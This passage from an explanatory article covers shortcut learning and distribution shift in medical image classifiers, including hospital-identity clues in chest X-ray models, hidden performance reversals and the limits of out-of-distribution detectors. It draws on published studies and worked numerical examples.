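More data can help, but only up to a point. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains the preference as a trade-off between the length of a rule's description and the length of the data's description given that rule. In the example, the average penalty per patient is 0.199 for a rule that uses only the mark and 0.142 for one that uses both clues. If a lesion detector adds 100 units to the rule's description, in the same units as the penalty, including it shortens the total description after about 1,800 patients. A larger training set could therefore lead a network to learn the lesion sign, but training would still not favour dropping the mark. The paper also identifies cases in which more data does harm, because it leads a network to learn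 complex but unreliable clues.

Removing the preference for simplicity altogether would not solve the problem. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that much research credits this preference with helping networks generalise to new cases in the ordinary way.

### Pneumonia and the identity of the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this problem with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

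A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH together had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from both, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The combined figure is higher because many of the pairs it counts compare a sick patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from the NIH, and knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking the images by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

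Networks can easily learn to identify which hospital an image came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and from Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians place on patients to show left and right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

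Zech and colleagues tested whether pneumonia models use the hospital's identity as a clue by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Each set contained 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with pneumonia in 5% overall. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the AUROC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals but was only 0.641 in Indiana. The gain at the training hospitals evidently came from recognising the hospital, but the loss in Indiana is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the confidence intervals for 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

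Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

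### COVID-19 and the source of the images

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied a more extreme case, which DeGrave (2024) presents in full in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Several well-known models for detecting COVID-19 had learned from positive images from scientific publications and other online sources, and negative images from an NIH collection that contained no COVID-19. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

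DeGrave and colleagues trained a network on data of this kind. Its AUROC was 0.992 on held-out images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from other hospitals. The gap was similar for all the network designs they tried, including much simpler ones. It also persisted when they counted an external image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in labelling did not explain it.

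They then edited individual images to see what the network was using. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. They repeated the marker swap on a random sample of images and confirmed that the network used the markers throughout the dataset.

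However, cropping each image to its central 75% to remove the markers did not improve performance on external images. The researchers suspect that the network switched to other clues, such as the patient's position or the texture of the image. Better data helped more in a separate comparison, where a training set with positive and negative images from the same hospitals and period gave an external AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.70 for a set about twenty times larger that mixed sources.

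Some shortcuts also work at a new hospital, so external validation may fail to expose them. In both main datasets, for example, COVID-19 was more common in men than in women, and networks could easily recognise a patient's sex from the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from genuine signs of the disease. They inferred this from several indirect tests, since they could not remove every shortcut and measure the remaining performance.

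### Shortcuts in newer models

The models in these two studies were mostly convolutional networks, which build up features from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Many newer models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches, compute features for each patch and combine them into a summary of the whole image. *Beyond Classification* (2026) suggests that combining the features may create further shortcuts, because the summary can support a correct diagnosis even when it has little connection to the patches that show the lesion. But it describes this possibility as underexplored in medical classification.

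Models that take a written question along with an image can also learn shortcuts from the question. If most questions about a fracture in the training data have the answer "yes", a model can do well on them without using the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) argues that, for this reason, standard benchmarks overstate how well such models reason from images, and proposes a way to measure how much they rely on text.

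In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped test images by how much of their variation in brightness was coarse and how much was fine, without using any information about the patient or the disease. The AUROC of their classifiers varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. The classifiers were trained on one American collection, and the pattern also appeared on three others. This suggests that properties of the image signal affect accuracy, but it isn't direct evidence of shortcuts, because some groups may just contain blurrier images or more difficult cases. The researchers work at AZmed, which sells software for reading X-rays.

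### When the training data do not decide

In the scanner example, the training data favour the mark, but training data can also favour neither clue. Suppose the mark, like the lesion sign, appears on 85% of sick patients and 15% of healthy ones. Then z is 0 when the two clues disagree, and following either clue gives 85% accuracy overall. Small chance differences in training then determine which clue a model follows. At a hospital where the mark is random, a model that follows the mark is right 50% of the time, while one that follows the lesion sign is still right 85% of the time.

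In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. The models scored about equally on images from camera types in the training data, but their scores diverged on images from a new camera type.

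D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural shortcut, where the best score in the training domain requires the wrong behaviour. In the original example, every successful training run would produce a model that relies on the mark, so choosing among runs would not help. The developer would have to change the data or the training objective. When the procedure is underspecified, some runs may already produce models that behave well. The developer can find them by testing on images from another source, but not by collecting more test images from the first hospital. Because runs can differ in this way, a good external result for one run is weak evidence of how the next will perform.

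### When a contextual clue is legitimate

One could argue that a model should use some of these clues because they carry real medical information. For example, staff at Mount Sinai used portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and such patients are more likely to have pneumonia. Doctors also take this kind of context into account.

Whether a clue counts as a shortcut depends on the model's purpose, just as the right level of abstraction does. If a hospital wants to know which patients should have their X-rays read first, a model that ignored the use of a portable scanner would discard useful evidence. If the hospital wants to know whether the image itself shows signs of pneumonia, the type of scanner should not affect the answer.

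This defence does not apply to the COVID-19 models. Their positive and negative images differed because of how researchers had assembled the collections, so most of the differences had no medical meaning. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "sampling-induced" for correlations created by the way a dataset was assembled and "world-induced" for those that exist outside it. Only world-induced correlations could be legitimate evidence.

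Even a correlation that holds almost everywhere can be useless for diagnosis. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, a leak of air into the space around the lung, by inserting a chest tube. Zech and colleagues note that the tube appears in many of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax. A model that detects tubes might therefore do well at most hospitals. But in an emergency department, it could miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

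A doctor using a model may also count the same evidence twice. Pneumonia rates of 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department correspond to odds of about 0.70 and 0.49, so being on a ward multiplies the odds by about 1.4. If a doctor has already allowed for this and then combines her estimate with the output of a model that also reflects it, she multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 1.4.

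A model can therefore legitimately use context if the information exists before the diagnosis, its relation to the disease holds where the model is in use, and the doctor knows that the output includes it. It would be safer to have the model judge only the image, then separately adjust its output for the disease's prevalence on each ward. A hospital could then update the adjustment whenever it changed which patients receive portable scans. However, it is difficult to prevent the image model from learning the context anyway, because most regions of an X-ray can reveal where it came from.

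## Why good average accuracy at a new hospital can mislead

Testing a model at a new hospital can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, but its average accuracy may still hide this. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 of its patients. For 300 of them, a shortcut learned at the training hospital points to the wrong answer. The other 700 are ordinary cases. Model A relies heavily on the shortcut. It is right on 95% of the 700 ordinary cases and 40% of the other 300, or 665 + 120 = 785 patients. Model B relies on the shortcut less. It is right on 85% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the others, or 595 + 180 = 775 patients.

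A hospital that compares only the averages, 78.5% and 77.5%, will choose model A, even though it misdiagnoses 180 of the 300 patients in the difficult group, compared with 120 for model B. Model A has the higher average only while the difficult group makes up less than a third of all patients. If it made up half, model A would score 67.5% and model B 72.5%.

### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on new data too, so averages seemed a good guide for some time. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, and tested each on held-out images from the training source and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points fell close to a straight line on many datasets. The line accounted for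 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models that classify small everyday photographs, when the new images came from a later collection with the same categories, and for 98.4% among 162 models that classify satellite images.

The line is straight only after a transformation of both axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the researchers replaced each accuracy with its probit, the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. Suppose the fitted line is

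new probit = 0.9 × familiar probit − 0.4

A model with 84% accuracy on familiar data then has a predicted probit of 0.5 on the new data, or 69% accuracy. A model with 95% accuracy on familiar data is predicted to reach 86%. Both lose accuracy, but the second model is still more accurate than the first. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data mostly moved it along the line rather than off it.

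Many researchers took this pattern as a sign that harmful shortcuts are uncommon. Relying on the scanner mark in the earlier example raised accuracy at the training hospital but lowered it elsewhere. If models differed mainly in how much they relied on such a mark, the line through the points would slope downwards. An upward slope suggests that they differ mainly in other ways. They may still use shortcuts, because a shortcut that every model used equally would lower the whole line without changing its direction.

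The relationship was also much weaker in the study's hospital data. Camelyon17 is a collection of small tissue images, some containing breast cancer that has spread, from several hospitals that stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on familiar images, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range remained wide after Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each model. A year later, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reported cases in which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on new data. The paper pointed out that in such cases, researchers who select models by their accuracy on familiar data will miss the best ones.

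### Searching for hidden reversals

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that an upward line for all new cases can hide a downward line for many of them. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a subset as follows:

(i) Train many different models on the familiar data and record each model's accuracy on held-out familiar images.

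(ii) Every model is tested on every new image and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model's accuracy on any subset of the images is then its average score on that subset.

(iii) Choose a subset size, such as 50,000 images.

(iv) The program searches for the subset of that size with the lowest correlation between the models' familiar accuracy and their accuracy on the subset. There are too many subsets to try them all, so it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights in small steps, much as in training a network. A penalty keeps the sum of the weights close to 50,000.

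Step (v) is to measure the correlation again on models that were not used in the search. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% are used to choose its settings, and the final result comes from the remaining 20%.

A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line, and −1 means they lie exactly on a falling one. The researchers trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell whether an image shows any abnormal finding, then tested them on a fifth collection, from a single institution. The correlation was 0.85 over all 71,433 new images, but −0.99 on a selected subset of 30,000, −0.83 on one of 50,000, and close to zero on one of 60,000.

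The researchers count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. The table gives the largest subset with a reversal in each dataset.

| New data | All new cases | Correlation, all cases | Largest subset with a reversal | Correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 |
| Tissue images, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 |
| Tissue images, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 |
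| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 |
| Objects in photographs | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 |
| Wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 |

The size of these subsets can overstate how many patients the stronger model is worse for. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That model may still be better for many of the patients in that share. In the example of models A and B, a subset of the 300 difficult cases and 500 ordinary ones contains 80% of the patients. Model A is right on 120 + 475 = 595 of these 800 patients and model B on 180 + 425 = 605, so the ranking is reversed for the subset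 even though only 30% of all patients are difficult cases. OODSelect searches for a reversal at a given subset size, so its large subsets may similarly contain many patients for whom the stronger models do better.

Correlation also does not measure how much accuracy is lost. The stronger models could be slightly worse or much worse on a subset and produce the same correlation of −0.99. In the tissue data, every model still did better than chance on the selected images.

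For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the selected patients with the rest. They report that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with a widened central chest. But the selected patients are not a clearly separate clinical group. Images without any finding made up 39% of their images and 38% of all images, and images with one category of pleural abnormality made up 68% and 61%.

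### Could the search create the reversals?

A search over thousands of images can find a pattern where none exists. Suppose we rank ten models by their accuracy on familiar images, and this rank has no bearing on their accuracy on new ones. Each model is right on any new image with probability 0.7, independently of the others. On about 36% of the new images, the five lower-ranked models will give more right answers than the five higher-ranked ones by chance. If we selected only those images, the lower-ranked models would appear much more accurate than the higher-ranked ones. If we then trained ten more models and tested them on the same images, this reversal would disappear.

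This is why the final measurement uses models that the search did not. The reversals in the table also appeared in that measurement, so they are unlikely to come from chance errors by particular models. But networks of similar design may make similar errors, so the researchers also ran the search on some families of networks and the final measurement on others. The reversal for the chest X-rays was then weaker but still present.

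Random subsets of at least 5,000 chest X-rays had correlations of about 0.85, so taking a smaller sample does not by itself cause a reversal. Choosing the images that looked least like the training data, according to the features of a separate pretrained model, did not produce the reversals either. The researchers also recalculated the results using only the rank order of the models, which limits the influence of a few unusual ones. The chest X-ray reversal remained, but the rank correlations on the subsets in the table were positive for hospital 5 (0.28) and the sketches (0.35), so those two reversals may depend on a minority of outlying models.

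These checks all vary the models or the way of choosing images, but they measure a reversal on the same images used to find it. They therefore show that other models tend to repeat the pattern on the same patients, but not that a hospital could recognise a new patient for whom the stronger model is likely to be wrong.

They also do not establish that shortcuts are the cause. If an image's label is wrong, a model that reads the image correctly is marked wrong, so stronger models will do worse on it, and the same pattern will appear in new models. The researchers tried to rule out label errors and general difficulty by examining the images that the most models got wrong. The correlation there was mostly near zero, but it reached −0.44 for the 7,500 most-missed chest X-rays. Cohen and colleagues found that radiologists often disagree about chest X-ray labels, so wrong or inconsistent labels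 could explain part of the reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also shows that noisy data can reverse the relationship when combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the label.

The evidence is strongest for the chest X-rays, where the reversal is large and persists in most of the checks. This evidence supports the cautious claim by Salaudeen and colleagues in their conference abstract that a positive correlation "can be" an artefact of combining different kinds of cases. A hospital should therefore examine results for separate groups of patients, even when the average is good.

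### Five kinds of test

How much we can conclude from a good result also depends on how the test cases differ from the training cases. The table lists five test designs, from the smallest difference to the largest.

| Test cases | What a good result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| New patients at the same hospital | The model has not just memorised its training images | Whether it uses shortcuts that work throughout the hospital |
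| Patients from later dates | Performance has survived the changes at that hospital so far | Whether it uses shortcuts that have not changed |
| Patients at a new hospital | The model does not depend entirely on clues peculiar to the first hospital | Whether it uses shortcuts common to both, and how it would do at a third |
| A disease left out of training | Something learned from other diseases is useful for this one | Whether the same holds for less similar diseases |
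| An organ left out of training | Something learned from other organs is useful for this one | Which knowledge carried over, and whether it is enough for a diagnosis |

A model can pass a test lower in the table and still fail one above it. It might detect masses in an organ it has never seen in images from the training hospital's scanner, but fail on a familiar organ in images from another hospital. Changing one thing at a time makes a failure easier to explain. If a chest model fails on kidney scans from another hospital, the cause could be the organ, the scanner or the labels.

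Leaving a disease out of training requires removing the patients who have it as well as the label. If X-rays showing lung tumours remain in the training set as negative examples for pneumonia, the model has already learned that tumours are not pneumonia. The researchers must also specify what counts as success, which could be that the model flags the image as abnormal or that a linear probe can detect the disease from the model's features.

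High accuracy on familiar categories doesn't reliably predict performance on new ones. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks on one set of categories of everyday objects, then fitted linear probes for categories absent from training. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on the familiar categories could differ markedly on the new ones. They also compared an older and a newer set of published weights for each of 20 network designs. The newer weights were always more accurate on the original categories, but for some designs the older weights transferred better. The number of independent directions in which a single category's features varied was a better predictor of transfer. Features that varied in fewer directions tended to transfer worse, perhaps because they were too specialised for the original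 categories.

Most published studies test their models only on internal data. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) examined 213 studies and found that only 40, or 18.8%, included an external validation. Another 166 used only internal tests, and 7 did not say how they tested. Even 18.8% overstates how often models were tested at new hospitals, because most of the 40 studies tested across public datasets, which could mean training on one year's edition of a competition dataset and testing on the next. Tests on patients from independent hospitals were rare. No study reported, in a form the reviewers could extract, how much performance fell with added noise, lower resolution or a change of domain.

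The externally validated studies had an average Dice score of 0.905, compared with 0.887 for the other studies, a difference that was not statistically significant. These averages come from different models tested on different data, so they do not show that a given model would score as well at a new hospital.

### Test cases in the pretraining data

Pretraining can make any of these tests easier than it appears. Developers often collect pretraining data from public sources, and many medical test sets are public, so a model may have already trained on the test images. If it has, a test described as "new hospital" may not involve patients who are new to the model. The leak is more serious if the model also trained on the labels or the radiologists' reports, but images alone can affect the features it learns.

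When Salaudeen and colleagues tested models that accept both images and text, without training them on the familiar data, the reversals disappeared. On the selected chest X-rays, for example, the correlation was 0.94. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence of robustness. The "familiar" and "new" images may have been equally new to these models, or both sets may have been in the pretraining data.

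The same uncertainty affects tests on a missing disease or organ. Removing every kidney scan from the fine-tuning data does not make kidneys new to the model if the pretraining data contained thousands of those scans. A claim that an organ was new to the model has to cover every stage of training, and outsiders cannot check that claim unless the developer discloses the pretraining data. Images that have never been published are a safer test.

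### Estimating accuracy without labels

New, private images usually have no labels, and labeling them takes radiologists' time. Several methods try to estimate a model's accuracy without labels, including one that uses the model's confidence. If the model is right on 90% of familiar images, this method finds the threshold that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images. If the model's confidence exceeds that threshold on only 75% of the new images, the estimated accuracy is 75%.

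Another method, from *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), uses several models. Measuring how often two models agree requires no labels, so we can plot their agreement on familiar images against their agreement on new ones. When the models' accuracies on the two sets of images follow a line, their agreement rates often follow nearly the same line. We can then fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy at the new hospital from its accuracy on familiar images.

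In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. Nine of the ten methods were effective on small photographs with artificial damage such as blur or noise, but only two were effective on Camelyon17.

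Results were even worse on chest X-rays. The researchers tested the models on ill women in CheXpert, a large X-ray collection, because this was the subgroup in which shortcuts were expected to do the most harm. One method was effective, and six had negative correlations, so they tended to give better scores to worse models. Four methods did relatively well across the whole benchmark, including the two described above, but none was effective on either medical dataset. The only method effective on both had a correlation of −0.85 on the dataset of online comments, so its success may not extend to other medical data.

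Yu and colleagues attribute the failures on such subgroups to shortcuts that make a model confidently wrong. For instance, a model that has learned to associate blond hair with women may be very confident that a blond man is not blond. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate the model's accuracy. A method that relies on agreement between models can fail for a similar reason, because two models that use the same shortcut will give the same wrong answers.

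A hospital therefore needs some labelled cases of its own, and its choice of cases affects how precisely it can estimate accuracy in a difficult group. In the example at the start of this section, a random sample of 100 patients would include only about 30 from the difficult group, so the estimate of model A's 40% accuracy in that group would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Labelling 100 patients from that group would reduce the margin to about 10 points, but the hospital would first have to know which patients belong to the group.

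## What a model does with a disease it has no label for

A hospital can use labelled cases to estimate how often a model misses pneumonia, but it learns little from that estimate about patients whose disease is not on the model's list. The model still produces an output for those patients, and the form of that output depends on how the final classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities.

### Choosing from a fixed list

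Many classifiers choose exactly one label. For each label k, the final classifier computes a raw score z_k from the features. The softmax formula then converts the K scores into probabilities:

p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z_1) + … + e^(z_K))

Suppose a model must choose between pneumonia, effusion and an enlarged heart, and it gives an image raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives probabilities of 94%, 5% and 2% after rounding. The model does the same calculation for an image of a kidney. Since the three probabilities always add up to 1, at least one must be a third or more, and the model has no way to answer "none of the three".

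The percentages depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of −4, −7 and −8 also give 94%, 5% and 2%. A kidney might match all three diseases very poorly but match pneumonia slightly better than the others, and the model would still output pneumonia with 94% confidence. At best, this figure is the chance of pneumonia assuming the patient has one of the three listed diseases.

Separate yes/no outputs, like those of the chest classifier in the first section, do not have to add up to 1. Scores of −4, −7 and −8 would give probabilities of 1.8%, 0.1% and 0.03%, which is a reasonable response to a kidney. But the kidney could equally well receive scores of 4, 1 and 0, which would give 98%, 73% and 50%. No kidney contributed to the training penalty, so training does not ensure that the outputs for a kidney will be low.

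### Confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of network eventually becomes more confident as its inputs become less like the training data. These networks use ReLU, an operation between layers that replaces negative values with zero.

A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, every raw score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. If we multiply all of an input's values by a growing number α, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, because the regions are convex and finite in number. There, each score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the label with the fastest-rising score gains a growing lead over the others.

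For example, suppose there are two labels, and in the last region the score for pneumonia is 0.5α + 1 and the score for effusion is 0.3α + 2. The gap between them is 0.2α − 1, so the probability of pneumonia is 73% when α is 10 and 99.99% when α is 50. The probability from a single yes/no output similarly approaches 0 or 1 as α grows.

The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two labels have identical weights in a region and that input values can grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not apply directly to images and does not prove that a kidney scan will receive a confident answer.

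Hein and colleagues ran experiments closer to the practical case. They scaled up images of random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. Across four datasets, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of these images. The effect was weaker on real photographs. A network trained on ten kinds of everyday object was on average 95% confident on new pictures of those objects and 80% confident on pictures of house numbers.

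The researchers then trained the network to give all ten labels equal probability on noise images. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80% to 26%, but its confidence on photographs of other everyday objects stayed at 76%. The extra training helped with images that looked very different from the original ones, but not with similar images of things that had no label.

### Ways of flagging unfamiliar images

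Developers can add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each image is and flags those above a threshold, instead of changing the model's probabilities. The system then abstains, meaning it withholds its diagnosis and refers the image to a radiologist. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then report the miss rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. They also report AUROC, with unfamiliar images in place of sick patients and familiar images in place of healthy ones.

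The simplest detector needs no further training and flags an image when the model's highest softmax probability is too low. It catches images that match all the labels about equally well, such as one with raw scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.9, whose highest probability is only 39%. It misses the kidney image to which the model gave a 94% probability of pneumonia. It can also flag an ordinary chest X-ray with a faint patch that could be either pneumonia or effusion.

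A model's confidence can even be higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. When it labelled something as a grasper, its average confidence was 79% on familiar videos and 94% on images of robotic kidney surgery on pigs.

Distance methods use the encoder's features instead. A common version computes the average features of the training images for each disease, then measures how far a new image is from the nearest average. Differences count for more in features that normally vary little. Suppose that among pneumonia images one feature has a standard deviation of 2 and another, independent of the first, has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a new image differs from the pneumonia average by 2 on both features, its squared distance is

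(2 / 2)² + (2 / 0.5)² = 1 + 16 = 17

The average squared distance for pneumonia images is 2, so this image would look unusual even if the softmax output gave one label a high probability. Another version measures the distance to the nearest training images rather than to an average.

Distance methods miss an unfamiliar image if the encoder gives it familiar features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance method could detect dogs. The AUROC was only 0.54. The features of dogs and cats overlapped heavily because training had never required the network to tell them apart. A chest encoder might likewise give tumours and pneumonia overlapping features, and a confidence threshold would not help.

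Even if the encoder separates a new disease from the known ones, most of its features may be irrelevant to the difference and add noise to the distance between them. On everyday photographs, Li and colleagues raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most useful combinations of features. But they needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose these combinations, and combinations that improved detection on one set of images made it worse on others.

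Developers can also train the model further, for example by adding an "other" label and training it on examples that fit none of the existing labels. This works only if later unlabelled cases resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It assigned bottles and cans to "other" but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which were closer to the known categories.

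Wagner, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *DIsoN*, avoid the need for such examples by training a new network for each image they want to check. The procedure is as follows:

(i) Start with the diagnostic model's encoder and a new final classifier with two outputs, "this image" and "training image".

The hospital trains this network on the new image, while the developer trains a copy on the original training images whose label matches the model's prediction. After each round, they exchange and average the weights, so neither has to share any images.

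(iii) Stop when the network reliably recognises the new image and correctly classifies at least 85% of the training images.

The method flags an image if separating it from the rest took only a few rounds, because an image with unusual content should be easy to separate.

Random crops, flips and similar changes to the images make it harder for the network to succeed by memorising the new image. Because training continues to adjust the encoder, this method can pick up details that the original encoder ignored. On chest X-rays, it detected pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.63 for a confidence threshold. But it still missed 61% of the pacemakers, as well as 40% of rulers in skin photographs and 68% of breast ultrasound images containing text. Each check takes 40 seconds to 4 minutes.

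### Another organ or a similar disease

Detectors generally do much better when the unfamiliar image shows another organ than when it shows a similar disease in the same organ. Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The table gives the AUROC of three of these detectors. The method in the last column measures distance at many layers of the network instead of only in the final features.

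| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence | Distance, final features | Distance, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI, healthy or Alzheimer's | Near: strokes, brain tumours, brain CT | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| | Far: heart and abdomen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tissue from one type of cancer | Near: other types of cancer | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| | Far: cell samples from other medical tests | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
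| Gallbladder surgery | Near: other abdominal surgery and instruments | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| | Far: bowel polyps and eye surgery | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

Confidence was little better than guessing on the near cases. Its average miss rate was 92%, compared with 51% for distance in the final features. The surgery results show that cases that differ more are not always easier to detect. The AUROC of 0.33 means the model was usually more confident on polyps and eye surgery than on the operations it knew.

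The many-layer method has an average miss rate of only 12% on the near cases, but Gutbrod and colleagues warn that its results may be misleading. Its early layers respond to edges and colours, which vary with the scanner and how the laboratory stains its slides. The method did much worse on one of the tissue datasets, where the type of cancer was different but the institution, scanner and staining were the same. Its success elsewhere may therefore come largely from recognising a change of equipment. The method also used some images from the unfamiliar datasets to decide how much weight to give each layer.

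Wagner and colleagues tested their method on the same tissue collection. The method missed 5% of the far cases and 81% of the near ones.

Results on unknown skin diseases are similarly poor. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested eight existing detectors on a model that knew 40 skin conditions, using 158 others as unknown diseases. Miss rates ranged from 77% to 90%. Their own method creates practice examples from the edges of known lesions, since these look more like an unknown disease than healthy skin does. On images of bowel tissue, its miss rate was 38%, compared with 51% for the best existing detector.

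### Three questions about an unfamiliar case

These studies test whether a detector can recognise images from outside the training data. A hospital may instead want to know whether the correct diagnosis is missing from the model's list, or whether the prediction is wrong. These three questions can have different answers, as the following cases show for a model that must choose between pneumonia, effusion and an enlarged heart.

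| Case | Model's answer | Is the image unusual? | Is the right answer missing? | Is the prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, X-ray from a new type of machine | Pneumonia | Yes | No | No |
| Faint pneumonia, familiar machine | Effusion | No | No | Yes |
| Tumour that looks like pneumonia, familiar machine | Pneumonia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kidney CT | Pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes |

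With separate yes/no outputs, a fifth combination is possible, because three low probabilities for the patient with the tumour would all be correct.

The medical benchmarks mix these questions. Wagner and colleagues tested a chest X-ray model that looked for an enlarged heart. A pacemaker makes the image unusual, but the heart is still either enlarged or not, so one of the model's answers is still correct. In the brain data of Gutbrod and colleagues, distance in the final features detected scans from a different scanner or MRI setting with an AUROC of 0.96, the same as for the near cases in the table, even though the labels "healthy" and "Alzheimer's" still applied to all of those scans. A hospital cannot use a detector that flags both groups equally to identify which patients have an unlisted disease.

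Unusual images are not necessarily harder for a model to classify. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained 50 networks to recognise ten types of object in simulated radar images with heavy noise added. They then removed the noise and used a nearest-neighbour distance to flag unusual images. For one network, the detector flagged 1,218 of 1,345 images, but the network classified 93% of the flagged images correctly. On real radar images of the same objects, the detector flagged fewer images, but the network made more errors.

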